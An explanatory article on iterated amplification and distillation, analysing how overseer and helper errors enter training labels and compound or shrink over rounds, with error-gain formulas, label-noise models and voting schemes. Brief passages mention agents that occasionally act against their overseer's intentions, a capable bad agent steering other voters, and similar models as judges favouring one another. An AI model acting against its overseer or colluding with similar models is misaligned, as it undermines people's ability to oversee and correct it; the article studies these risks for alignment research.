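# How an overseer's errors change over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation

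## What is a round of amplification and distillation, and where do mistakes enter?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on tasks that are too hard for a person to do, or even judge, without help. A human overseer breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to give that answer directly. The overseer can use the improved model to take on somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on small algorithmic problems. Other writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

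Training needs a signal that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can readily say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and waiting to see how a design works out takes about a decade. Amplification builds a signal for such questions from smaller judgements that people can make. However, it also puts the model's own answers into the data that trains its successor. If the overseer makes a mistake, or a copy of the model returns something false, the wrong answer can become training data, and the next model may repeat it when assisting the overseer. How far anyone can trust the final model depends on whether such mistakes die out, persist or build up over many rounds.

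### One question, once around the loop

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) illustrate the loop with long multiplication in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, though they never ran this example. Suppose the current model can multiply two-digit numbers and can multiply round hundreds by 19, but fails at 384 × 19. In the amplification step, the overseer splits the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and adds their answers, 5,700 and 1,596, to get 7,296.

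In the distillation step, the model trains on a large set of pairs like the question "384 × 19" and the answer "7,296" until it can produce such answers without splitting the problem. An amplification step followed by a distillation step makes one round. In the next round, the overseer can split a larger multiplication into pieces of the size the model has just learned to solve. Without distillation, the overseer would have to split every problem down to single digits, and as Evans and colleagues note, the number of calls to the model can then grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

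Christiano and colleagues write H for the human overseer, X for the agent in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the composite system of H working with several copies of X. Human time is scarce, so they add a human-predictor, H', a model that imitates H's part of the work. Four processes run side by side:

1. Amplify^H(X) answers sampled questions, and the software records everything H decides: which subquestions to ask, and what final answer to give after seeing the subanswers.
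2. H' trains on these transcripts.
3. Amplify^H'(X), with the predictor in H's place, answers questions in bulk.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

Because the four overlap, rounds have no clear boundaries in practice. Describing them as two alternating steps is a simplification that makes errors easier to count. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, reduces it to one repeated line of pseudocode, `A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))`, where A is the model.

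At the start, X answers at random and gives H no useful help. H can still answer the simplest questions alone. X learns to answer those, and H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple pieces. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a search procedure improves on a neural network's moves and the network then learns to predict the outcome of the search. The two differ in how errors are corrected. Go has a winner, so a network that drifts into bad moves loses games, and those losses correct it. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no such external objective, and that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results.

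### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems with exact answers. X had to repeatedly apply a permutation of 64 items, evaluate a variable in a chain of 64 assignments, sum a function over all inputs matching a wildcard pattern, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find the root of the tree containing a given point. No person took part, and H was a hard-coded algorithm for splitting each problem. For example, to apply a permutation 2k times, H has X apply it k times, then k more times to the result. At the bottom of the recursion, H could submit "primitive" questions, such as where a single application sends an item, which always received correct answers immediately, without going through X.

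X learned all five problems almost as fast as an identical model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed at most tens of thousands of examples of decomposition from the expert, ranging from 6,000 calls to H for the chain of assignments to 24,000 for shortest paths, while direct supervision took tens of millions of labelled examples.

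But H was an algorithm that carried out the intended decomposition correctly every time, so the experiment does not test overseer error. OpenAI explained in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that a real human would introduce complications and that it had not yet tried using one. A year later, Evans and colleagues still listed robustness to noise in the training data among the questions for future projects.

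The training curves for the permutation problem show that both steps of the loop introduced some error. X was always less accurate than Amplify^H'(X), the system it was imitating. Amplify^H'(X) was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because each deeper answer needs several correct answers from X. These errors stayed small enough for training to succeed. It helped that H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which kept some bad subanswers from producing confident wrong labels. The problems also became harder only once X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training set, though those answers came from Amplify^H'(X) and could be wrong. On these toy problems the researchers could also check X against the true answers, which nobody could do for the design of a transit system.

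### Five places for a mistake

The multiplication example has room for every kind of error that the loop allows.

| Where the mistake enters | What goes wrong with 384 × 19 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The overseer asks for 300 × 19 and 80 × 19 and forgets 4 × 19 | 7,220 |
| Sub-answer | A copy of the model returns 1,586 for 84 × 19 | 7,286 |
| Recombination | The overseer drops a carry when adding 5,700 and 1,596 | 6,296 |
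| Judgement | Two copies disagree about 84 × 19 and the overseer trusts the wrong one | 7,286 |
| Distillation | The training label is correct, but the trained model gets the sum wrong on its own | 7,269 |

A bad decomposition is the hardest of these mistakes to repair later, since it can spoil an answer even when every helper is right. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one helper gets 3, 5 and 90, another gets 4, 9 and 40, and each reports the second-smallest number in its own part. Their reports, 5 and 9, are both correct, but the answer for the whole list is 4, and the overseer can't recover it from those reports however carefully it merges them. It needed to ask each helper for its two smallest numbers.

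Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula for systems that split a long text among several workers. They measure how much of the ideal score the system keeps, and write that fraction as a product:

ρ_sys = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the fraction of the ideal score that remains after splitting the task, given perfect sub-answers and the best possible merging. ρ_agg is the fraction of that remainder kept by the actual merging, still with perfect sub-answers, and ρ_model accounts for the further loss from wrong sub-answers. If each factor is 0.95, the system keeps about 86% of the ideal score. The losses vary a great deal from task to task. In experiments with texts of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), splitting generally beat a single pass for finding numbers and answering questions. It did badly at guessing the name of a masked speaker in a script, where the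 clues are scattered across the whole text.

Results from more recent models show how much amplification depends on how the problem is split. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code that divides a problem and calls further models on the pieces, which is amplification with a model in the overseer's role. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with this set-up, and 65.6% when the prompt also gave hints on how to decompose. On the benchmark's mathematics problems, however, the score fell from 26.0% alone to 5.6% with unaided decomposition, then rose to 32.0% with hints. An amplified system can therefore do worse than the single model it is supposed to improve, and a loop that distilled its answers would train the next model on worse answers than the original model gave alone.

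Zhang and colleagues also saw wrong sub-answers spread. Letting helpers call their own helpers raised GPT-5's score on one task from 58% to 76%. The same change made the open model Qwen3-Coder slightly worse on average, because it often wrote code with syntax errors and its helpers then did too. There is less evidence on recombination alone. Xu and colleagues found a clear gap between a simple hand-written prompt and one from a planning model that coordinated how partial results were combined. But the planner also changed what the workers had to report, so part of that gap comes from decomposition.

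Errors of judgement arise when the overseer decides whether an answer is good, which of two answers is better, or how much weight a consideration deserves. Both carelessness and the rules of the task can cause them. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised parts of a book and then summarised the summaries. Labelers judged each summary only against the model's input, which at the upper levels was itself a set of summaries. A faithful summary of a mistaken one would therefore earn a good mark, and the researchers did find that errors accumulated. They thought access to the original book might have helped.

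Distillation adds its own errors. In the 2018 design, they can enter when X is trained to imitate the whole system and when H' is trained to imitate the overseer. *DynaFlow* (2026) is relevant to H'. It trained a coordinating model on a teacher's examples of delegation, keeping only those that had led to correct final answers. The trained coordinator still passed information on badly and made wrong judgements that steered its helpers towards wrong answers. This filter also requires known correct answers, which the tasks that motivate amplification lack. Evans and colleagues consider perfect distillation by X unlikely, because a single pass through a network cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. They expect larger errors on questions unlike those in training. A model that can reliably judge its own confidence could limit the damage by returning to the slow, amplified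 process when unsure.

### Mistakes as label noise

Errors of decomposition, sub-answer, recombination and judgement can all pair a question with a wrong answer in the training data. A distillation error begins in the model, but it can reach the data one round later, when that model serves as a helper. Machine-learning researchers call the differences between recorded and correct labels "label noise", and the share of wrong labels the "noise rate". They have studied for decades what a student model learns from noisy labels. Much of that work also applies to an overseer who errs, but which parts apply depends on the pattern of the errors. Here x is the question, y is its correct label and ỹ is the label in the data.

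Noise is class-conditional when the chance of an error depends only on what the correct label is. Picture an overseer who marks steps in proofs as valid or invalid and is a little too lenient: she passes 20% of the invalid steps and rejects 2% of the valid ones, whatever the proof is about. A small table, the transition matrix T, describes her completely, with entries T_ij = P(ỹ = j | y = i):

| | Recorded as valid | Recorded as invalid |
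|---|---|---|
| Step is valid | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Step is invalid | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If both error rates were equal, the noise would be symmetric, which is the simplest case. But some labellers are lenient and others are strict. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical account of human labelling, lists such stable tendencies as a source of error, along with the difficulty of the item.

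With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the particular question as well as the true label, so P(ỹ | y, x) changes with x. An overseer who checks short proofs perfectly but makes mistakes in long ones produces this kind of noise, as does one who adds reliably except when a sum needs a carry. Earlier proofs that a sufficiently flexible learner ends up with the right classifier covered only symmetric and class-conditional noise, according to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), which aims to extend them. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a popular real-world dataset, showed that its label errors depend on the individual item. Amplification probably produces instance-dependent noise even with a flawless overseer, since accuracy in the 2018 experiment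 fell as questions needed more levels of splitting.

Label noise is adversarial when someone or something chooses the wrong labels to make the student fail. For example, an overseer reviewing code might label programs honestly but always approve those with one particular security hole. He could have a far lower noise rate than the lenient proof-checker and still do much more damage. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) found comparatively little research on such attacks. It also points out that the class-conditional and instance-dependent models both assume that a single process produces all the noise in a dataset. That assumption fits amplification poorly, because H, H' and the copies of X all contribute to the labels and make different kinds of errors.

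### What the label-noise picture leaves out

Label noise presupposes a correct label, which 384 × 19 has but the design of a transit system may not. Several designs may be defensible, depending on how someone weighs cost against coverage, so two careful overseers can disagree without either making a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) named this human label variation, avoiding "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all hold. Such variation is common in the human preference data that developers use to train language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets, where labellers disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Estimating an overseer's noise rate from disagreement alone would give a figure several times too high for those datasets. The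 estimate can also be too low, since labellers who share a misconception agree with one another.

The other omission is which questions get asked. Studies of label noise usually take the questions as given and let only the labels go wrong, whereas in amplification the overseer's decompositions help determine what X has to answer. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up as well as the questions people care about. They chose their distributions to guarantee this, but in a realistic setting the system's designer would have to ensure it. If an overseer splits problems in an odd way, X receives questions unlike its training data, and its answers to those questions are the least reliable.

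An overseer can also make a mistake by leaving out a subquestion. In OpenAI's example, a person might break the problem of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks could interact. If the overseer leaves out the interactions, the plan for the whole network will be wrong, even though every remaining subquestion can still have a correct label. An audit of those sub-answers would then find no errors.

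## How can a small error rate become a large one within a few rounds?

Combining the answers of several helpers can give a result less reliable than any one of them. Paul Christiano gave an example in 2016, which the online textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* restates. A model behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time, and an overseer combines ten of its decisions, any one of which can ruin the result. All ten are sound with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the combination fails about 9.6% of the time. Christiano's example concerned agents that occasionally act against their overseer's intentions, but the arithmetic is the same for helpers that occasionally get an answer wrong.

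Suppose developers distil this combination perfectly, so that the new model also fails 9.6% of the time, and the overseer combines ten of its answers in the next round. The failure rate rises to 63%, and one more round takes it to 99.996%. By then each answer depends on 1,000 answers from the original model, and the chance that all of them are right is about one in 23,000. Starting with a better model only delays this rise, by one round for each tenfold reduction in the initial failure rate. A model that failed once in a million times would reach 9.5% after five rounds, 63% after six and nearly 100% after seven.

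The figure of 9.6% assumes that the ten copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. The combination would fail only 1% of the time if they always failed together, and 10% of the time if no two ever did, which is the highest rate that any pattern of failures can produce. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that when errors are independent, a system that needs n sub-answers and doesn't check them fails at most n times as often as a single agent.

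### When only some mistakes get through

Only some wrong sub-answers change the final answer. Let N be the number of sub-answers and s the chance that one wrong sub-answer changes the final answer. To multiply 384 × 19, the overseer adds two partial products, and almost any mistake in either one makes the total wrong, so s is close to 1. Suppose instead that ten helpers each look for the largest number in a different tenth of a list, and a helper that errs reports a number that is too small. The mistake changes the final answer only if that helper's part contains the largest number in the whole list. The chance of that is one in ten, so s is 0.1.

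If each sub-answer is wrong with probability e, and a wrong sub-answer spoils the final answer with probability s, then each sub-answer has probability s × e of spoiling the final answer. With N sub-answers, and errors rare enough that two seldom occur together, the probability that a sub-answer's error spoils the final answer is about N × s × e. The error gain g is therefore about N × s, which is 2 for the multiplication and 1 for the search.

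Each round also adds mistakes of its own in decomposition, recombination, judgement and distillation. Calling the total of these new errors a, and the error rate after round t e(t), gives:

e(t+1) = a + g × e(t)

The table shows what follows when a is 1% and the first model also errs 1% of the time.

| Error gain g | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
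| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 8.9% | Settles at 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 11% | 21% | Grows by 1 point a round |
| 1.2 | 9.9% | 32% | Formula exceeds 100% | Grows exponentially |

When g is below 1, the error rate levels off at a/(1 − g), where each round removes as many mistakes as it adds. Halving a then halves the final error rate. When g is 1.2, halving both a and the starting error only delays the growth by about four rounds.

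A small difference can decide which of these outcomes occurs. With ten sub-answers, g is 0.9 if 9% of wrong sub-answers change the final answer, and 1.2 if 12% do. An overseer would need to trace many mistakes to tell those two cases apart, and after five rounds the error rates would still be only 4.7% and 9.9%.

### What is the gain in practice?

Published measurements of "error amplification" are easy to misread as values of g. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations. They report an amplification factor of 17.2 for teams whose members work independently and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. They define this factor as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produce while working. *Biological Motifs for Agentic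 Control* cites both figures next to its bound on failure rates, but the factor can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed about 53% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9.

The measured ratio of failure rates was between about 1.1 and 1.3, but results differed greatly between tasks. Teams with a coordinator cut failures in financial analysis from 65% to 37%, since agents could research a company's filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, using independent agents raised failures from 43% to 83%. These ratios aren't values of g either, because they combine mistakes a team inherits from its members with mistakes that teamwork introduces.

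Researchers can separate the two by planting errors in the messages between agents and counting how many reach the final result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study that did this over 29,000 runs. With faulty messages, a flat arrangement of agents still succeeded on 53% of tasks, because the evidence could reach the result by another path. Sequential and hierarchical arrangements succeeded on about 3%. This result is discouraging for amplification, which is hierarchical, although the overseer can build in alternative paths. The study also found that 21% of failures gave no immediate signal, and an overseer who sees nothing wrong would pass such answers on as training labels.

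### Where the formula breaks down

The recursion is an illustrative model, and it becomes inaccurate once errors are common. It counts a final answer twice if two wrong sub-answers spoil it, so the error rate it gives can exceed 100%. Replacing g × e with the exact chance that at least one mistake gets through, 1 − (1 − s × e)^N, removes the double counting. With ten independent sub-answers, the error rate then settles at about 8% instead of 10% when g is 0.9. When g is 1.2, it settles at about 39% instead of reaching 100%, which is still far too high for the answers to be of much use.

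The formula also assumes that every round moves on to questions one level harder. In the 2018 experiment's permutation problem, each answer combined two answers from X, so N was 2, s was close to 1 and g was about 2, but training still succeeded. The simplest questions always received correct answers, and further training on questions of the same depth did not add another level for mistakes to pass through. A gain of 2 is tolerable if a is small and there are few levels. If a is 0.1% and the initial error rate is zero, the error rate is about 3% after five levels but over 20% after eight.

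The values of a, N and s will probably change between rounds. Harder questions may need more sub-answers, which raises N, while a more capable model may help the overseer spot inconsistencies, which lowers s. The overseer could also have several copies of the model answer the same subquestion and compare the results, which Christiano calls reliability amplification. A student may also average out some of the random mistakes in its training labels. A single error rate also doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong. A model that errs on 1% of all questions might err on every sum that needs a carry, and an overseer whose decompositions produce many such sums would get wrong answers far more than 1% of the time.

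### Copying without decomposition

Errors can build up even if nobody splits a question into parts. Consider a loop in which every label is either "valid" or "invalid", and each round copies the previous round's labels but flips a fresh random share f of them. A label is wrong after the round if it was right and the round flipped it, or if it was wrong and the round left it alone. Therefore:

e(t+1) = f × (1 − e(t)) + (1 − f) × e(t) = f + (1 − 2f) × e(t)

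Rearranging gives 1 − 2e(t+1) = (1 − 2f) × (1 − 2e(t)), so each round multiplies 1 − 2e by that round's 1 − 2f. If all the labels start out correct and each of ten rounds flips 5% of them, 1 − 2e falls to 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so about 33% of the labels end up wrong. This is less than 50%, the sum of the ten flip rates, because some later flips undo earlier ones.

In the same recursion with a = 5% and g = 0.9, the error rate levels off because the gain is below 1, but it does so at 50%, where the labels carry no information. A gain below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a useful model, since the final error rate also depends on how many new mistakes each round adds.

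With only two possible labels, a second mistake always repairs the first, but such repairs are much rarer when a question has thousands of possible answers. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of language models on multi-step problems, derives a bound for this case. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, and c the highest probability that a step turns a wrong input into a right output. As the number of steps grows, the error rate tends to at least ε/(ε + c). If ε is 1%, this lower bound is 10% when c is 9%, 50% when c is 1%, and about 91% when c is 0.1%.

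In such a chain, each answer depends on only one earlier answer, so the gain can't exceed 1. Errors grow exponentially in Christiano's example because the overseer uses many sub-answers at once.

### Growth along a sequence of actions

The best-known results on compounding errors come from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions, but they concern a different kind of growth. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. For example, if a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, it has few views from the edge of the road to learn from, so if it drifts there it may keep making mistakes until the journey ends. If it errs with probability ε at each of T steps along the expert's route, it has T chances to go off course, and each can lead to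 up to T mistakes, so the bound is T²ε. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, that allows 10 mistakes on average, where independent errors would give 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that follows the flipping rule. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes is the error rate from the flipping rule, summed over all T steps. With ε at 5% and ten steps, it makes about 2.1 mistakes on average, instead of the 0.5 it would make if it always had the correct previous item. The paper's method for limiting the damage, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The bound then becomes uTε, where u is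 the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to T.

Here T counts the steps that one trained model takes, while t in the recursion counts rounds of training. A model can drift over a long sequence after a single round, and a loop that trains on one-word answers can have a gain above 1 even though such answers are too short for drift. If X writes a long answer piece by piece, drift within the answer raises a, the distillation error that each round adds, and that error carries into later rounds.

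Recent work suggests that drift is often milder than the quadratic bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models. They proved that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task if the total reward has a fixed range and the learner's class of models can represent the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

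The condition that the model can represent the expert is hard to meet in iterated amplification, where a single model has to imitate an overseer and a tree of helpers. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this condition, error can again grow with the length of the sequence, even when some model in the class would imitate the expert well. They also proved that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this in the worst case. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), copying the expert's recorded actions also got markedly worse on longer tasks, and comparison with the results of Foster and colleagues suggested that the learner's inability to represent the expert mattered more than a shortage of data. Exponential growth along a sequence is mainly a worry for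 robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it can occur with continuous actions, whereas for discrete ones, such as the words of an answer, the growth is at most polynomial.

These results all treat the expert's behaviour as the standard to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to that of a fallible overseer. Its expert takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and the learner has to match what the expert would achieve without those mistakes. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the amount of data it needs grows roughly as (1 − η)^−H, where H is the number of steps. With η at 5%, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200, because hardly any long demonstration is free of mistakes. If the learner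 can instead ask the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself, the amount of data needed grows only with the square of H.

That is encouraging for the distillation step, since an overseer can comment on the student's own attempts. But the expert in this analysis has the same noise rate throughout training. In iterated amplification, the student helps produce the next round's demonstrations, so any mistakes it keeps will raise η for its successor.

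## Can voting and cross-checking remove errors faster than amplification adds them?

A standard way to get reliable results from an unreliable machine is to run the same calculation three times and keep the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability e, at least two of the three fail with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is about 0.03% when e is 1%. Christiano's reliability amplification uses a similar method to counter the growth of failures in his ten-decision example. But his agents can't simply compare outputs, because many of their questions have more than one acceptable answer.

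### Three agents and an approval vote

The system samples three agents, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an answer. Each agent then votes for as many of the proposals as it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. Two bad agents can get a bad answer chosen, but this is rare when e is small. Having one bad agent among the three is much more common, with a probability of about 3e. If the system picked a proposal at random in that case, it would pick the bad agent's a third of the time, which would bring the failure rate back to e. To get the failure rate below e, the two sound agents have to recognise good proposals better than chance.

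Voting offsets amplification only if a lone bad agent rarely gets its way. Let q be the chance that it does in a vote among three agents. The vote multiplies a small failure rate by about 3q, and combining ten answers multiplies it by about 10. The error gain is the product of the two, so it is below 1 only if q is below about one in 30. If q is 10%, a vote cuts a 1% failure rate to about 0.3%, but combining ten answers raises it to about 3%. Christiano suggests repeating the procedure. A further vote among the winners of three votes would lower the gain to about 0.9 when failures are rare, but would take nine agents per subquestion.

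Voting and cross-checking work only if the sound agents can settle on one answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents that pick among the hundred at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree, a vote can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, so it can't bring the failure rate below 1%. A sequence of decisions is harder still. Three sound agents may begin with three different plans, and once the system takes one agent's first step, the others can't take over if that agent later fails. The agents would need to work out a joint plan that any of them could continue.

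Christiano also assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A bad agent much more capable than the other two could win the argument, or steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't foresee. Agents that have to criticise each other's proposals also have less time to think about the question, so voting makes the system less capable as well as more reliable.

He expresses this trade-off as an inequality. Suppose ordinary amplification raises capability by Δ′ and makes failures R′ times as common, while voting lowers capability by Δ and makes failures R times as rare. The two together can improve both capability and reliability if

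Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If an amplification step multiplies the failure rate by R′ and a voting step divides it by R, undoing the damage from one amplification step takes log R′ / log R voting steps. Those voting steps must lose less capability than the amplification step gained. With ten sub-answers, R′ is about 10. An independent three-way majority vote at a 1% failure rate has an R of about 34, so one voting step removes more errors than one amplification step adds. If voting only halved the failure rate, it would take more than three voting steps. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet the capability condition.

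### Working the numbers

The following model is only an illustration. As in Christiano's example, the overseer combines ten sub-answers and any wrong one spoils the result. But three copies of the model now answer each subquestion, failing independently, and the overseer takes the majority. If the overseer adds no mistakes and distillation is perfect, the error rate after a round is

e(t+1) = 1 − (1 − 3e² + 2e³)^10

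where e is the rate before the round. For small e this is close to 30e².

| Starting error rate | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.0002% | Almost zero |
| 3% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 4% | 4.6% | 9.7% | 77% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 39% | Almost 100% |

With voting, error rates that start below about 3.5% shrink faster and faster over repeated rounds, while higher rates grow. Using five copies per subquestion raises this break-even point to about 11%. Without voting, a starting rate of 1% rose to 63% in two rounds.

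For the same number of calls, voting on each sub-answer removes more errors than voting once on the whole answer. If the overseer asks three copies for each of ten sub-answers and takes the majority each time, it makes 30 calls and the whole answer is wrong 0.3% of the time. If it instead uses the 30 calls to work out the whole answer three times and votes at the end, each attempt fails 9.6% of the time and the majority is wrong up to 2.6% of the time.

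The overseer's own mistakes add new errors at some rate a in each round, as in the earlier recursion, so a has to be added to the formula. With a at 0.5%, a starting error rate of 1% settles at about 0.6%. But if a is above roughly 0.85%, the error rate can't settle at a low level, whatever the starting point. With a at 1%, it rises only from 1% to 3.7% over the first ten rounds, then passes 50% in the fourteenth. Developers who watched such a loop for ten rounds could easily conclude that it was under control.

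John von Neumann found the same kind of threshold in 1956, when he studied how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. He also used duplication and majority votes. The parts that take the votes can fail too, so the method works only if each part's failure rate is below a certain limit. His analysis assumed that parts fail independently.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded badly formatted answers and those that reached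 a 750-token limit, because both often came from confused reasoning.

Suppose that a call gives the right answer with probability p and that there is only one wrong alternative. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If a model errs once in a thousand steps, voting on each step until one answer is three votes ahead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Otherwise, more voting makes a wrong answer more certain to win.

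Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model didn't have to find a decomposition. Each step also had a single right answer that software could match exactly. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents split the problem themselves and vote on the splits, the partial answers and the ways of combining them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This procedure closely resembles the amplification step, but the researchers didn't train a model on the answers.

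Failures in the puzzle were not fully independent. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step took 18 votes, and in two sampled wrong answers to that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end. In an earlier check, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors on the same step, but this is weak evidence of independence. If the model erred about once in a thousand steps, each run contained only about ten errors, and even if copies shared 10% of their errors, there would be no overlap about a third of the time.

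### When the voters share their mistakes

Voting cannot remove failures common to all the copies. Suppose these make up a share r of each copy's failures, and the rest are independent. Each voted sub-answer is then wrong with probability at least r × e, so combining ten of them gives an error gain of at least about 10r, however many copies vote. If r is more than a tenth, errors grow from any starting point. If r is 5%, the break-even point for three-way votes falls from 3.5% to about 1.9%, and a round can at best halve the error rate.

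This limit assumes that r stays the same as the model improves, which may be too pessimistic. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a different model, in which a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of a question, pushes all the voters towards or away from a mistake. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows that with unlimited voters, the error rate of the majority approaches

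Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ measures how strongly the hidden factor ties the voters together. With ρ at 0.6, voting cuts an error rate of 1% to 0.13%, and ten voted answers together fail 1.3% of the time, so errors grow. Starting from 0.1%, voting leaves 0.003% and ten answers fail 0.03% of the time, so errors shrink. A sufficiently accurate model could then escape the trap even though its copies share many of their mistakes. There is some empirical support for this kind of model: *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted one to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and it predicted the committees' losses on new items.

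### How much do language models share?

Most measurements compare different models, whereas iterated amplification uses copies of one model. The measurements are still useful because replacing some copies with other models is an obvious way to make the voters more independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a vote among three models, two wrong answers win only if they match, so this agreement makes voting less effective. But these figures don't estimate r, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

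Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers and adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the same holds from round to round, r could rise as e falls, which would weaken the hope that accurate models escape the trap. The paper also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge that shares a helper's misconception will accept the helper's mistake, so handing the overseer's judgement to another model doesn't remove the problem.

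Newer results give a more direct estimate of r. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open-weight models whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, that probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is now the ordinary correlation between their errors. In the model with common failures, this correlation is close to r when errors are rare. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of 0.25 for the models' written answers. A three-way vote on true-or-false questions fails at least as often as any two of its voters fail together, so with equally accurate voters, a correlation of 0.25 implies a gain of at least 2.5 for ten sub-answers. These models made many mistakes, however, and the correlation may be lower for a model that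 rarely errs.

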